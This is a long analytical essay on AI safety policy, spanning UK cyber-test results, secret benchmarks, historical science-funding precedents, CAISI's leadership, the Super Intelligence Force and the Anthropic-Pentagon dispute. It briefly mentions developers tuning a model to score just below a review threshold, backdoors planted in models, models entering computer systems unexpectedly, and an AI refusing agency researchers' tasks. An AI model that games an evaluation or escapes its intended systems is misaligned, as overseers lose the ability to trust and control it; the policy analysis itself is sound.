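Britain continued to publish test results. On 1 December the AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had completed Zero Energy, its hardest cyber test, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The test took five months to build. GPT-6.2 Astra finished it in just over five hours without human help, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. The institute said that no human team had defended the network and that the models had run without their usual safeguards.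 It also called the results a minimum estimate of what the models could do.

This is close to a controlled comparison. Altman said OpenAI had submitted Astra for the American review, but the American findings remain unpublished. Both governments treat AI as a security problem and work with their intelligence agencies, so the security framing cannot by itself explain why the United States has not published. The British institute also published a result that could embarrass a leading company, which counts against the prediction in its general form.

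### Turning nuclear secrets into a public safeguard

Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains American nuclear weapons, shows another way of handling secrets. A company can't easily test whether its model gives dangerous advice on nuclear weapons, because the people who know which answers are dangerous aren't allowed to tell anyone without a clearance. The company's staff might also create Restricted Data by writing down good test questions.

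The NNSA began testing Claude in a secure setting in 2024. It then drew up a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear subjects from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors, and shared it in a form that Anthropic's staff could use. The company used the list to train a classifier, a program that sorts conversations automatically. In *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* (2025), Anthropic reported that the classifier was right about 96% of the time in early tests on a few hundred artificial prompts, catching nearly 95% of the dangerous ones and raising no false alarms. Anthropic also used the classifier on real conversations with Claude and offered the method to other companies.

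The weapons data stayed secret, but the safeguard went into public use and the company published its error rate. Outsiders still cannot check whether the indicators cover the right dangers. Artificial prompts written from a list are also likely to be easier to sort than questions from a real weapons scientist trying to hide his purpose. But the NNSA released something useful while working under the strictest secrecy law in American science, so classification alone does not prevent an agency from releasing useful information.

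### What secrecy protects and what it costs

The best reason for a classified benchmark comes from Hickok, a critic of the executive order, who argues that adversaries could study a public one to learn which attacks the government can and cannot detect. Publishing a report that describes an unrepaired flaw in widely used software also gives attackers a head start. A developer that knew the exact threshold could tune a model to score just below it. Public test questions soon end up in training data, after which a high score may show only that the model remembers the answers.

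All these reasons for secrecy apply to details such as the test questions, scoring rules and particular flaws, but much less to the conclusion that a model can break into a well-defended network. Attackers gain little from knowing that conclusion, but it may be very useful to a bank deciding how quickly to replace old software. Computer security researchers have also long published the details later than the conclusion. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, usually gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, which other researchers can then use to check the claim.

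On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director confirmed that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use, but judged that there was no immediate and widespread threat. They did not name the systems affected (The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026)). The statement let companies plan and gave attackers little help. But the same day, the NSA also called the discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Both descriptions could be true, and readers could not judge how worried to be without the details.

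A published conclusion informs people but doesn't let them check it, because checking takes more than a score. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that testers who look only at an agent's final answer can miss a serious mistake it made along the way. If the NSA's testers made that error, only someone who could read the full test record would notice. Lapp could work out the fallout from Japanese reports because radioactive dust had landed where others could measure it. Testing an unreleased model leaves no such evidence outside the company and the agency that tested it.

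In 2012 officials gave up on a redacted version of the bird flu papers partly because they had no way to share the full papers with the people who needed them. The executive order does create a way to share a dangerous technology selectively, but the trusted partners are there to protect infrastructure, and nobody has the job of checking whether the tests are any good.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes filling that gap with research centres that already work for the government and hold security clearances, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. They would assess the benchmark before cleared federal officials made the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The centres take no money from AI developers, so they would have no stake in letting a model through, but they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They could catch a technical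 error in the NSA's test, but that dependence would make it harder for them to say publicly that the agency was testing for the wrong danger.

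## Who pays for the research

People are generally careful about criticising whoever pays them, which is a problem for the Federation's proposal. But a funder can also redirect a field without making anyone nervous or forbidding anything. Suppose a government announces large grants for research on one danger. Scientists who already study it hire more staff, and others shift the emphasis of their work slightly so that it qualifies. Universities create posts in the subject because the grants will help to pay for them. The new professors take on students, who learn which problems lead to a thesis and a job. Ten or twenty years later, those students are refereeing papers and awarding grants, and they tend to favour questions that resemble their own.

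Research money could shift toward the threats that officials have named without anyone losing a grant. If new money doubles a field's funding and all of it goes to one subject, the other subjects keep their budgets, but their share of the total falls by half.

### The dispute over postwar physics

The historian Paul Forman's 1987 article "Behind Quantum Electronics" examines who paid for American physics between 1940 and 1960. Kaiser (2020), a historian of physics, went through its figures in a lecture at MIT. American spending on basic physics research grew by a factor of 25 over about 15 years from the eve of the Second World War. In 1949, defence agencies provided 96% of the money for basic physics at universities. Forman counted the Atomic Energy Commission as a defence agency because it was responsible for nuclear weapons. Congress founded the National Science Foundation in 1950 as a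 civilian funder of basic research, but by 1954 the defence share had risen to 98%.

The money also paid for training. After the war, the number of physics doctorates grew twice as fast as in all other fields combined, and after Sputnik the number of departments offering them doubled. Demographics don't explain the growth, since the share of Americans in their late twenties was falling at the time. When the boom ended, the number of physics doctorates fell more steeply than in other fields.

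Forman argued that military funding had turned physics towards techniques and devices the armed forces could use, while physicists went on believing they chose their own problems. His main example was quantum electronics, the field that produced the laser. Charles Townes thought of the laser's forerunner, the maser, in 1951, while in Washington for a meeting of a committee the Navy had asked to find ways of generating shorter radio waves. Nobody ordered him to invent it, but he was working with the Navy's support on a problem it cared about, and his solution also turned out to be very good physics.

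Daniel Kevles disputed this account three years later in *Cold war and hot physics*. He agreed that defence agencies were the main patrons of American civilian science between 1945 and 1957, but found that physics flourished and became more varied under them. Particle physics, which had little military use, grew along with microelectronics, which had a great deal. Physicists also influenced their patrons, through a Science Advisory Committee that gave them access to the White House from 1951. Kevles's more basic objection was that a historian can't show that money distorted physics without knowing what physics would have become without it, and he denied that there was any true course for physics to depart from.

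The historians Kevles and Forman hardly disagree about the money. Kevles is right that nobody can say what undistorted physics would have looked like, but Forman's argument holds in a weaker form, because some subjects plainly grew when they did for military reasons. Physics Today cites Benjamin Wilson's argument that the hope of shooting down missiles with lasers led to nonlinear optics, the study of how very intense light behaves in matter. It also notes that half of the research money from the Office of Naval Research (ONR) went to nonmilitary work, mostly at universities.

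Wolfe points out in *Defending Cold War Science* that accounts that only trace funding cannot explain that generosity toward pure research. Her explanation is ideological. Soviet leaders boasted that the state planned their science for practical results, so American leaders promoted open science, free from government interference, to advertise their own system. Paying for pure research was a way of competing with the Soviet Union. A security funder without that motive would have less reason to support work it could not use.

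The growth in student numbers also changed the questions physics students learned to ask. *How the Hippies Saved Physics* (2011), an earlier book by the historian who gave the MIT lecture, describes how teachers of very large quantum mechanics classes stopped discussing what the theory means and set more calculations. Essays about the nature of reality are hard to mark in large numbers. The Pentagon had no view on whether students should discuss such questions, but its demand for trained physicists helped make them look unprofessional for a generation.

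### The Navy and the ocean

Naomi Oreskes's *Science on a Mission* (2021) examines how US Navy funding affected oceanography. The Navy wanted to know how sound travels underwater so it could hunt submarines and hide its own. Sudden changes of temperature with depth interfered with sonar, so it paid scientists to study them. In a review also titled *Science on a Mission*, Watkins and Ohnesorge write that Oreskes credits this interest with drawing attention to a part of ocean circulation that almost everyone else had ignored, and that an important model of the deep ocean came out of it.

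Animals mattered much less to the Navy. Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography* recounts that in 1965 the marine scientist Frederick Aldrich proposed using the Navy-funded submersible *Alvin* to look for giant squid, but sea life was a low priority. Watkins and Ohnesorge point out that scientists therefore had little incentive to study the harm that the Navy's own technology did to underwater life.

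The gap caused trouble decades later. Oceanographers looking for new work at the end of the Cold War proposed measuring ocean warming by timing loud pulses of sound sent across the water. Marine biologists and members of the public objected that the noise might hurt whales and other mammals. *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that the oceanographers were surprised and had no good evidence to answer with, because they had spent their careers on the physical side of the ocean and barely knew the biologists. Oreskes calls such gaps "domains of ignorance". Of all the precedents, this is the best example of people assuming that a problem did not exist because the research on it was missing.

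The oceanographer Briscoe, who did research at Woods Hole with ONR money and later worked at ONR himself, thinks she is wrong. He recalls that ONR's managers looked for the best people and let them study what they liked. In the early 1970s, after ONR had funded his group's proposals, he came across a document in which its staff had made up a military relevance for the work so that they could pay for it. He also complains that the main example he can find, in a very long book, of something ONR refused to fund is the giant squid.

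Briscoe's evidence is first-hand and deserves weight, but he concedes more than he seems to realize. He writes that nobody can fund everything, so the Navy chose broad areas such as physical oceanography and geophysics. A physical oceanographer could therefore be entirely free while a marine biologist could not get time on a ship. There were scientists in both positions, and Briscoe mostly knew those in the first. Oreskes also found that scientists later played down the military purposes of their work, including *Alvin*'s first three years of naval missions. For both reasons, asking a funder's grantees whether they feel free is a poor way to find out whether the funder has redirected a field.

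### The microbiologists' letter of 2005

Federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from $414 million in 2001 to about $7.6 billion in 2005. Some of the money paid for high-security laboratories, which would need staff and grants for decades. On 4 March 2005 *Science* published an open letter to Elias Zerhouni, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Richard Ebright of Rutgers University organised the letter, and more than 750 microbiologists signed it. They had searched a public database of grants for the names of microbes and compared grants from the five years before 2001 with those made since.

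| Subject of the grants | 1996–2000 | 2001–January 2005 | Change in total | Change in yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority bioweapon agents | 33 | 497 | 15 times as many | 17 times as many |
| Other disease-causing microbes | 627 | 457 | −27% | −16% |
| Harmless microbes used as models | 490 | 289 | −41% | −32% |

The last column corrects for the second period being eight months shorter, a flaw that NIH's infectious diseases institute, NIAID, pointed out in its reply. The correction makes the falls smaller but doesn't remove them. NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005) also objects that searching grant summaries for a word is unreliable, since more of them mention plague than study the plague bacterium. That could inflate the first row but does little to explain the other two. A more serious objection is that the signatories counted grants from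 only four review panels, while the number of panels assessing NIAID's grants in bacterial physiology grew from 21 to 30 between 2000 and 2004. Some of the missing grants may have gone through a different panel.

NIAID argued mainly that the biodefence money was new. Without it, the agency said, NIH would have received $1.5 billion less in 2003, and the money might have gone to another department with less interest in academic microbiology. NIAID's budget for everything except biodefence rose by 52% between 2000 and 2005, from $1.74 billion to $2.65 billion. Over the same years, its biodefence budget rose from $33 million to $1.66 billion, or from 2% of the agency's total to 39%. Both sides could therefore cite accurate figures, because funding for other research grew while its share of the budget fell from 98% to 61%.

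These totals cannot settle the complaint about model microbes, because they include large programmes such as AIDS research and could rise even while funding for a small subject fell. A NIAID chart shows grants for bacterial physiology increasing after the biodefence money arrived, but it does not separate biodefence grants from the rest. *Biodefense spending by the numbers*, Miller's article in *The Scientist*, sets out both sets of data and calls the result "certainly not a clear picture". According to *The Scientist*, NIH scientists sent Zerhouni their own letter that March, with 77 signatures, and did not blame biodefence for the shortage of grants. Growth in NIH's whole budget was slowing sharply by then, which would have made grants harder to get in every field.

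NIAID overstated its case when it said that biodefence had not taken money from anything else. In 2003 the White House wanted the agency to help pay for stocks of a new anthrax vaccine. Congress removed the extra money meant for the vaccine, so NIAID's director, Anthony Fauci, had to find $233 million over two years. He planned to take half of the first year's money from biodefence and half from AIDS and other research.

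Biodefence money also paid for research on common diseases. NIAID's list of biodefence pathogens had more than 50 organisms on it, including drug-resistant tuberculosis and several causes of ordinary food poisoning. Its research spending on *Shigella*, which causes dysentery, rose by 560% between 2000 and 2004, and on *Salmonella* by 270%, largely because of biodefence money. Officials had stretched the definition of a weapon to include diseases that people were already catching. This was good for public health, and it means we can't tell exactly what a budget paid for from its label.

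#### Papers for each million dollars

The select-agent laws of 2001 and 2002 also affected how much research the money bought. In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) compared publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws, with *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the laws did not cover, as a control. By most measures both fields were thriving, though the researchers had expected to find damage. More papers appeared each year, more people wrote them, and more organisations worked together. Collaboration with foreign scientists grew in Ebola research but shrank in anthrax studies that did not involve live, virulent bacteria.

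Biosecurity laws made research less efficient. The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* reports that every $1 million of funding produced an average of 17 papers on anthrax before 2002 and 3 afterwards. Discover's *Study* reports that the figure for Ebola fell from 14 to 6, while the control stayed the same. It attributes much of the extra cost to record-keeping, since staff had to document how they moved, guarded and used every sample.

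The *Klebsiella* control rules out a general fall in the productivity of microbiology, but it can't separate the effect of the new rules from that of the new money, because *Klebsiella* researchers got neither. Any field whose budget multiplies in two years will spend a lot on buildings and newcomers before it publishes much. NIAID was also pushing scientists to develop vaccines and drugs, which a count of papers doesn't measure. The study shows that select-agent research became two to five times as expensive per paper, and the security laws are probably one cause among several. If so, a subject's share of a security budget overstates its share of scientific findings.

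### Who pays for AI safety research

No public source adds up the world's spending on AI safety research, and the available figures cover different things. The best figures are for two government institutes, the American CAISI and the British AISI. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press story in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. It puts AISI's funding at almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply that AISI receives between $80 million and $90 million, which is consistent with the £66 million a year that its recruitment pages have advertised.

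The difference shows in both staffing and findings. AISI has more than three times the centre's staff. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that the American centre found. Officials had told the centre in June to stop releasing its reports, so it may have found some that nobody published.

Defence departments have far more money and spend most of their AI budgets on building and using AI. The Pentagon asked Congress for $1.8 billion for AI in the 2025 fiscal year. Its research agency, DARPA, announced a programme called AI Next in 2018 worth more than $2 billion over several years. Safety researchers would recognise some of DARPA's work as safety research. One programme paid universities to make AI systems explain their decisions, because soldiers will not rely on a machine they do not understand. IARPA, the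 research arm of the American intelligence agencies, has funded ways of detecting hidden behaviour that an enemy has planted in a model. Britain gave its Laboratory for AI Security Research an initial £8.2 million in 2024. None of these bodies says how much of its AI budget goes on safety, and safety spending would be hard to separate from the rest.

Military contracts bring money to the companies directly. In June 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, but committed only about $2 million when it signed. A month later it gave Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts with the same ceiling. The contracts pay for military prototypes, so the money is income rather than a research grant. Anthropic's two-year contract could have brought in an average of at most $100 million a year, less than 2% of the more than $5 billion in annual revenue the company reported at the time.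 A customer that small has limited power over what a company studies, and Anthropic's refusal in 2026 to change its terms for the Pentagon suggests that it thought so too.

Philanthropists funded AI safety research well before governments did. The largest of them is Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Early in 2025 it invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them over five months. It has also paid for training programmes that place newcomers with experienced researchers, and it is the main funder of *Transformer*, according to the publication's own disclosure. One donor's ideas about catastrophic risk did a great deal to set the direction that some fear security agencies will change. Kevles's objection applies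 here as well, because governments had no undirected version of the field to distort.

The companies probably spend the most, but they do not publish figures. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superintelligent systems. It disbanded the team the following May, after both of the team's leaders had left, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received its share. A company that employed 100 safety researchers at $1 million each, including salaries and computing, would spend more than AISI's budget.

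AI companies also fund outside researchers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a grant fund called the Alignment Project, which began with £15 million in July 2025. By February 2026 it had £27 million, about a fifth of it from OpenAI, whose models AISI tests.

| Source | Amount | Date | What the money pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | $80–90 million a year | 2026 | Testing, research and grants |
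| CAISSI | $10 million a year, or about $15 million with the loan | 2026 | Testing, guidance and standards |
| Alignment Project | £27 million in total | February 2026 | Grants from AISI and its partners |
| Coefficient Giving | About $40 million over five months | 2025 | Grants for technical safety research |
| Pentagon AI budget | $1.8 billion (requested) | Fiscal year 2025 | Mostly building and using AI |
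| DARPA's AI Next | More than $2 billion over several years | Announced 2018 | AI research for defence |
| Pentagon contracts with four companies | Up to $800 million in total | 2025 | Prototypes for military use |
| Companies' own safety research | Not published | | Work on their own models |

### Whether security funders could redirect the field

Britain's AISI and America's CAISI are not yet large enough to dominate AI safety funding as the Pentagon once dominated physics funding. Defence agencies paid for nearly all basic physics at American universities in the 1950s, and biodefence took up two-fifths of NIAID's budget within four years of the anthrax letters. AISI and CAISI together have roughly $100 million a year. That may well be less than a single leading company spends on AI safety, and much of it pays for testing models, which leaves little for grants. A researcher who dislikes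 a security institute's priorities can apply to a philanthropist or take a better-paid job in industry, alternatives that few oceanographers had in 1955.

Security money matters more outside the companies. AISI's budget is about twice the size of Coefficient Giving's 2025 call for proposals, so it is already among the largest sources of safety research funding that no AI company controls. Its preferences could shape what university scientists study, particularly in Britain. Public figures don't show that those preferences have displaced other work so far, but nobody publishes spending by topic over several years, which would be needed to detect a shift in share like the one at NIAID.

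The precedents come from fields where the state was the rich patron. In AI the companies are, and the effects Oreskes found may recur with a company in the Navy's place. The Navy controlled *Alvin*, and scientists had to wait their turn. An AI company similarly decides which outsiders may study its unreleased models, and on what terms. The Navy had little interest in what its sonar did to whales, and a company likewise has more reason to study whether its model will embarrass it in front of customers than whether the whole industry is moving too fast. Watkins and Ohnesorge make a similar comparison with drug companies, which often don't publish the results of unfavourable trials.

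Company funding is also less stable. A federal programme with its own laboratories and review panels lasts for years after the politicians who started it have lost interest, whereas OpenAI closed its superintelligence team within ten months of announcing it. Governments can still influence what the companies study by buying their products or threatening to restrict them. These methods cost little and would not appear in any research budget. Looking only at grants would therefore understate security agencies' influence on AI by an unknown amount.

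The amounts could change quickly. Transformer describes a draft bill in Congress that would authorise $100 million for the American centre, ten times its regular budget and more than AISI has. When members of the House science committee tried to add more money to a smaller bill in June 2026, a rule limited them to $20 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that Congress might do nothing for a while, until "some scary thing happens" and people want to expand the centre. Biodefence funding grew this way. NIAID's biodefence budget was $42 million in the fiscal year that ended a few days after the first anthrax letters were mailed, and $1.16 billion two years later.

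## Who has authority to define the danger

If Congress gives the American testing centre more money, someone must decide which dangers it studies. For a few years after 1945, scientists had a large part in similar decisions about nuclear weapons because almost nobody else understood the bomb. They lost much of that influence once officials could choose among several groups of experts and controlled access to the secrets that advice depended on. If AI follows the same course, scientists will lose the authority to say what the danger is.

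### The Oppenheimer hearing

Oppenheimer's advisory committee opposed the hydrogen bomb in October 1949. Its members doubted that the available design would work, and six of the eight who took part also saw the weapon itself as the danger, writing that it "might become a weapon of genocide". Truman's other advisers thought the danger was that the Soviet Union would get it first, and Truman agreed with them.

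By 1953 Oppenheimer was only an occasional consultant to the Atomic Energy Commission. That November William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent, and President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off his access to secrets. The commission sent Oppenheimer a list of charges in December. Nearly all of them concerned communist friends and relatives, but one accused him of opposing the hydrogen bomb. He refused to resign and asked for a hearing.

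Oppenheimer's hearing ran from 12 April to 6 May 1954 before a board of three. The board had read his FBI file, which his lawyers could not see. The lawyers also lacked security clearance, so they had to leave the room when a witness discussed classified information. The physicist Edward Teller, who had campaigned for the hydrogen bomb, testified that he thought Oppenheimer loyal but wanted the country's interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more".

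The board found Oppenheimer loyal and discreet with secrets, yet voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing enough to raise doubts about using him again. The commission upheld the result by four votes to one on 29 June, the day before his contract was due to expire. It dropped the charge about the hydrogen bomb and relied on his character and associations. The only scientist on each body dissented. In 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, voided the decision because the process had been unfair.

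Oppenheimer had lost the argument over the bomb four years before the hearing, and the government could have stopped taking his advice without one. The physicist Isidor Rabi told the board that "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him, period". The hearing made giving advice riskier, since an adviser who had leaked nothing could now lose access to his field partly because officials disliked his views.

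Scientists as a group did not lose their influence permanently. Teller had a new weapons laboratory at Livermore to support his ideas, and after Sputnik Eisenhower brought a committee of scientists into the White House, where they helped make the case for a nuclear test ban. President Nixon abolished the committee in 1973, after some members had publicly opposed his policies. Meanwhile, civilian strategists such as Bernard Brodie and Albert Wohlstetter, at the Air Force-funded RAND Corporation, had made nuclear danger a question of deterrence, on which physicists had no special authority. This history suggests that officials will choose which experts to hear, and that experts who describe the danger in an unwelcome way will risk losing access, but not that scientists as a group will lose influence.

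### Burns, Fall and the vacancy at CAISI

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to direct CAISI, but he lasted only four days. Transformer reports that the White House stepped in to remove him, and that people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, which was then fighting the Pentagon in court. A Commerce Department official gave a milder account to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, saying that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department chose Chris Fall instead. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

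Both accounts could be true, since the department may have changed its mind because the White House told it to. The official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and did not criticise his competence. If his last employer was the reason, the case partly resembles Oppenheimer's, in which associations counted heavily. But nobody charged Burns with anything, and the department replaced him with an experienced manager of scientific research. So far, this looks like political screening of experts rather than their replacement by officials.

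Fall resigned within months. His departure is harder to interpret, because people leave such jobs for many reasons. The centre has had no permanent director since, and the head of its parent agency, NIST, has been filling in, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

In June, while Fall was in charge, the government restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. His office seems to have tested the technology only days earlier, and officials briefed him on what it could do. Transformer concludes that the centre's evaluations had little influence on the decision. It describes a struggle among people the president listened to, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the investor David Sacks and several business leaders. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, but it was Bessent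 and Wiles who pressed the Commerce Department to restore access.

The government had some of the best technical staff in Washington available for this decision. The centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions. But no law obliges officials or companies to act on what he and his colleagues find, so the centre had no such authority to lose. Two people familiar with its work told Transformer that its testing and research were continuing as before. Its scientists may still choose many of their own questions but have little say in what the government does with the answers.

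Other agencies have gained formal roles that the centre lacks. The June order on frontier models gave the NSA the job of setting the threshold for review. Three days later Trump signed a memorandum on the use of AI in national security. The White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026) is addressed to 15 officials, including the heads of the CIA, the FBI and the federal personnel office, but not the commerce secretary. The omission is understandable in a document mainly about the government's own use of AI, but less than two years earlier Biden's memorandum on national security and AI had given the Commerce Department's institute the central role in testing.

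The White House asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices, for reasons that are disputed. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and money. The history of the White House science committee partly supports both sides, because scientists gained influence when Eisenhower brought them in and lost it when Nixon sent them away.

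A bill before the House of Representatives, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would better protect the centre by writing its duties into law. It also calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Some members have talked of putting it in the Energy, War or State Department, because the Commerce Department's mission is to promote growth, which can conflict with safety. The Energy Department has supercomputers and long experience with dangerous secrets, but moving the centre there or to the War Department would make it part of a body that builds or uses weapons.

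### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump created a new body above all these agencies on 4 October 2026. The Super Intelligence Force coordinates federal policy on AI and reports to him and Wiles. Its chairman, Jay Clayton, is the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American spy agencies. He had held that post for two months and is neither an AI researcher nor a technology executive, as Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* points out. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* describes the careers of Clayton and his three vice chairs:

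| Leader | Present post | Earlier career |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton, chairman | Director of National Intelligence | Chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, federal prosecutor |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Solicitor general of Virginia, Senate lawyer |
| Emil Michael | The Pentagon's head of research and chief technology officer | Chief business officer of Uber |
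| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Managing partner of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz |

All four studied law, and none made a career in science, though Clayton's first degree was in engineering. The members include Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Bessent and Wiles. Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside the government.

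The White House released few details of the force, and most of what the public knows about its charter comes from the *Wall Street Journal*. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* summarises the *Journal*'s account. The force must review the risks of AI and how the government learns of hacks and other incidents, then recommend improvements that need no new legal authority. Officials expect it to leave industry mainly responsible for managing risk. It must report within 120 days, by February 2027, but it can continue after that or hand its functions to an agency. The charter also raises the question of whether the law should require companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get round their safeguards, according to the Hindustan Times.

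The force has no statutory authority of its own (Stan 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It matters because it determines who interprets the problem for the president. A few days before his appointment, Clayton told CNBC that "super intelligence is a national security issue" and rejected a pause in development (Asianet Newsable, *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*). He later told the *Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", because falling behind would increase other risks, especially those from adversaries. He added that being first would make those risks easier to deal with (Townhall 2026, *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar*). Truman's advisers made much the same case for the hydrogen bomb.

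Clayton does not deny that AI is dangerous. He told CNBC that the government had promoted aviation and its safety together and would do the same for AI. Aviation is a less comforting example than he implied, because Congress ended that arrangement in 1996. It removed the Federal Aviation Administration's duty to promote the industry after a crash in Florida killed 110 people and raised doubts about the agency's priorities.

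The force first met on 15 October. According to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, members agreed to develop ways for companies to warn the government early about breaches and other problems, and to set up a committee on law enforcement and consumer protection. They did not discuss new laws. The force wanted companies to take incident reporting seriously, and *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

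#### The study by the president's science advisers

At the same meeting the force commissioned a study of AI's risks from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. This gives scientific advisers a formal part in defining the danger, which counts against the prediction. But the force chose the topics, and one of the council's two chairs is Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's first AI adviser. He also takes part in the force, so he is helping both to set the study's questions and to answer them. Oppenheimer's committee was more independent, since its members were mostly working scientists who chose their own chairman. Officials still rejected its advice, so a more scientific council would not guarantee that they listened.

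Trump also ordered his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to draft a legal definition of "super intelligence" by late November. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that only Congress can change the definition in law, and that the order does not say whether Kratsios's draft will become public. If Congress adopted a narrower definition than the present one, some products could escape laws that now cover them. The draft could settle which products those are, though few people outside the White House may see it.

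#### The dates agreed in December

On 3 December, members of the force met the six companies that had signed the White House accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for stopping its models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, all by the end of 2026. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they will aim to have independent committees of their boards meet to review compliance.

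These are the first dated commitments from the accord, and one of them deals with models that act against their developers' intentions. But the companies choose and pay the auditors, and the White House described the standards as internal. Kupor had promised something stricter in October. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he said the government would not simply take the companies' word for their safety work, and he suggested that officials could check compliance themselves. That would require people who can judge a company's technical claims, and many of the government's experts with that skill work at the centre that has no permanent director.

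Some Democrats doubt that the force will provide much protection. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that it lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress, according to the Hindustan Times, and Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it was a public-relations exercise.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute over Claude is the clearest case of a company and a security department disagreeing about what is dangerous. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic insisted on its limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. When negotiations failed in February 2026, Hegseth announced he would treat the company as a "supply chain risk", and on 3 March he issued formal decisions under two laws.

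The Pentagon has a good democratic argument for its position. Voters elect the government that commands the armed forces, and nobody elected Anthropic to decide which lawful operations those forces may carry out. An officer also needs to know that a system will not refuse a task halfway through. But suppliers often attach conditions to their products, and a customer who dislikes the conditions can buy elsewhere. Hegseth's decisions went further and stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

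The two laws define a supply chain risk differently, which explains why the courts reached opposite results. One, section 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled that Hegseth had misused this law and permanently blocked the Pentagon from enforcing the designation. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the judge found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation unlawful retaliation.

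The other law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person" will tamper with a system or the information in it. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld Hegseth's decision under this act by two votes to one. The majority held that the government need not show hostile intent (Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026)). They found it enough that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use, and that a refusal during a real operation might lead to deaths. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version of Claude after deployment, but the judges thought the company's control over training gave it enough influence (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's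 *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026)). The dissenting judge thought the act did require malicious intent.

The appeals court also rejected the claim that Hegseth had punished Anthropic for speaking about AI safety. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority attributed the order to the company's refusal of a contract term. The California judge had viewed the same events as retaliation for speech. Anthropic has challenged the appeals ruling, but as of mid-November the Pentagon could still exclude its products from defence contracts.

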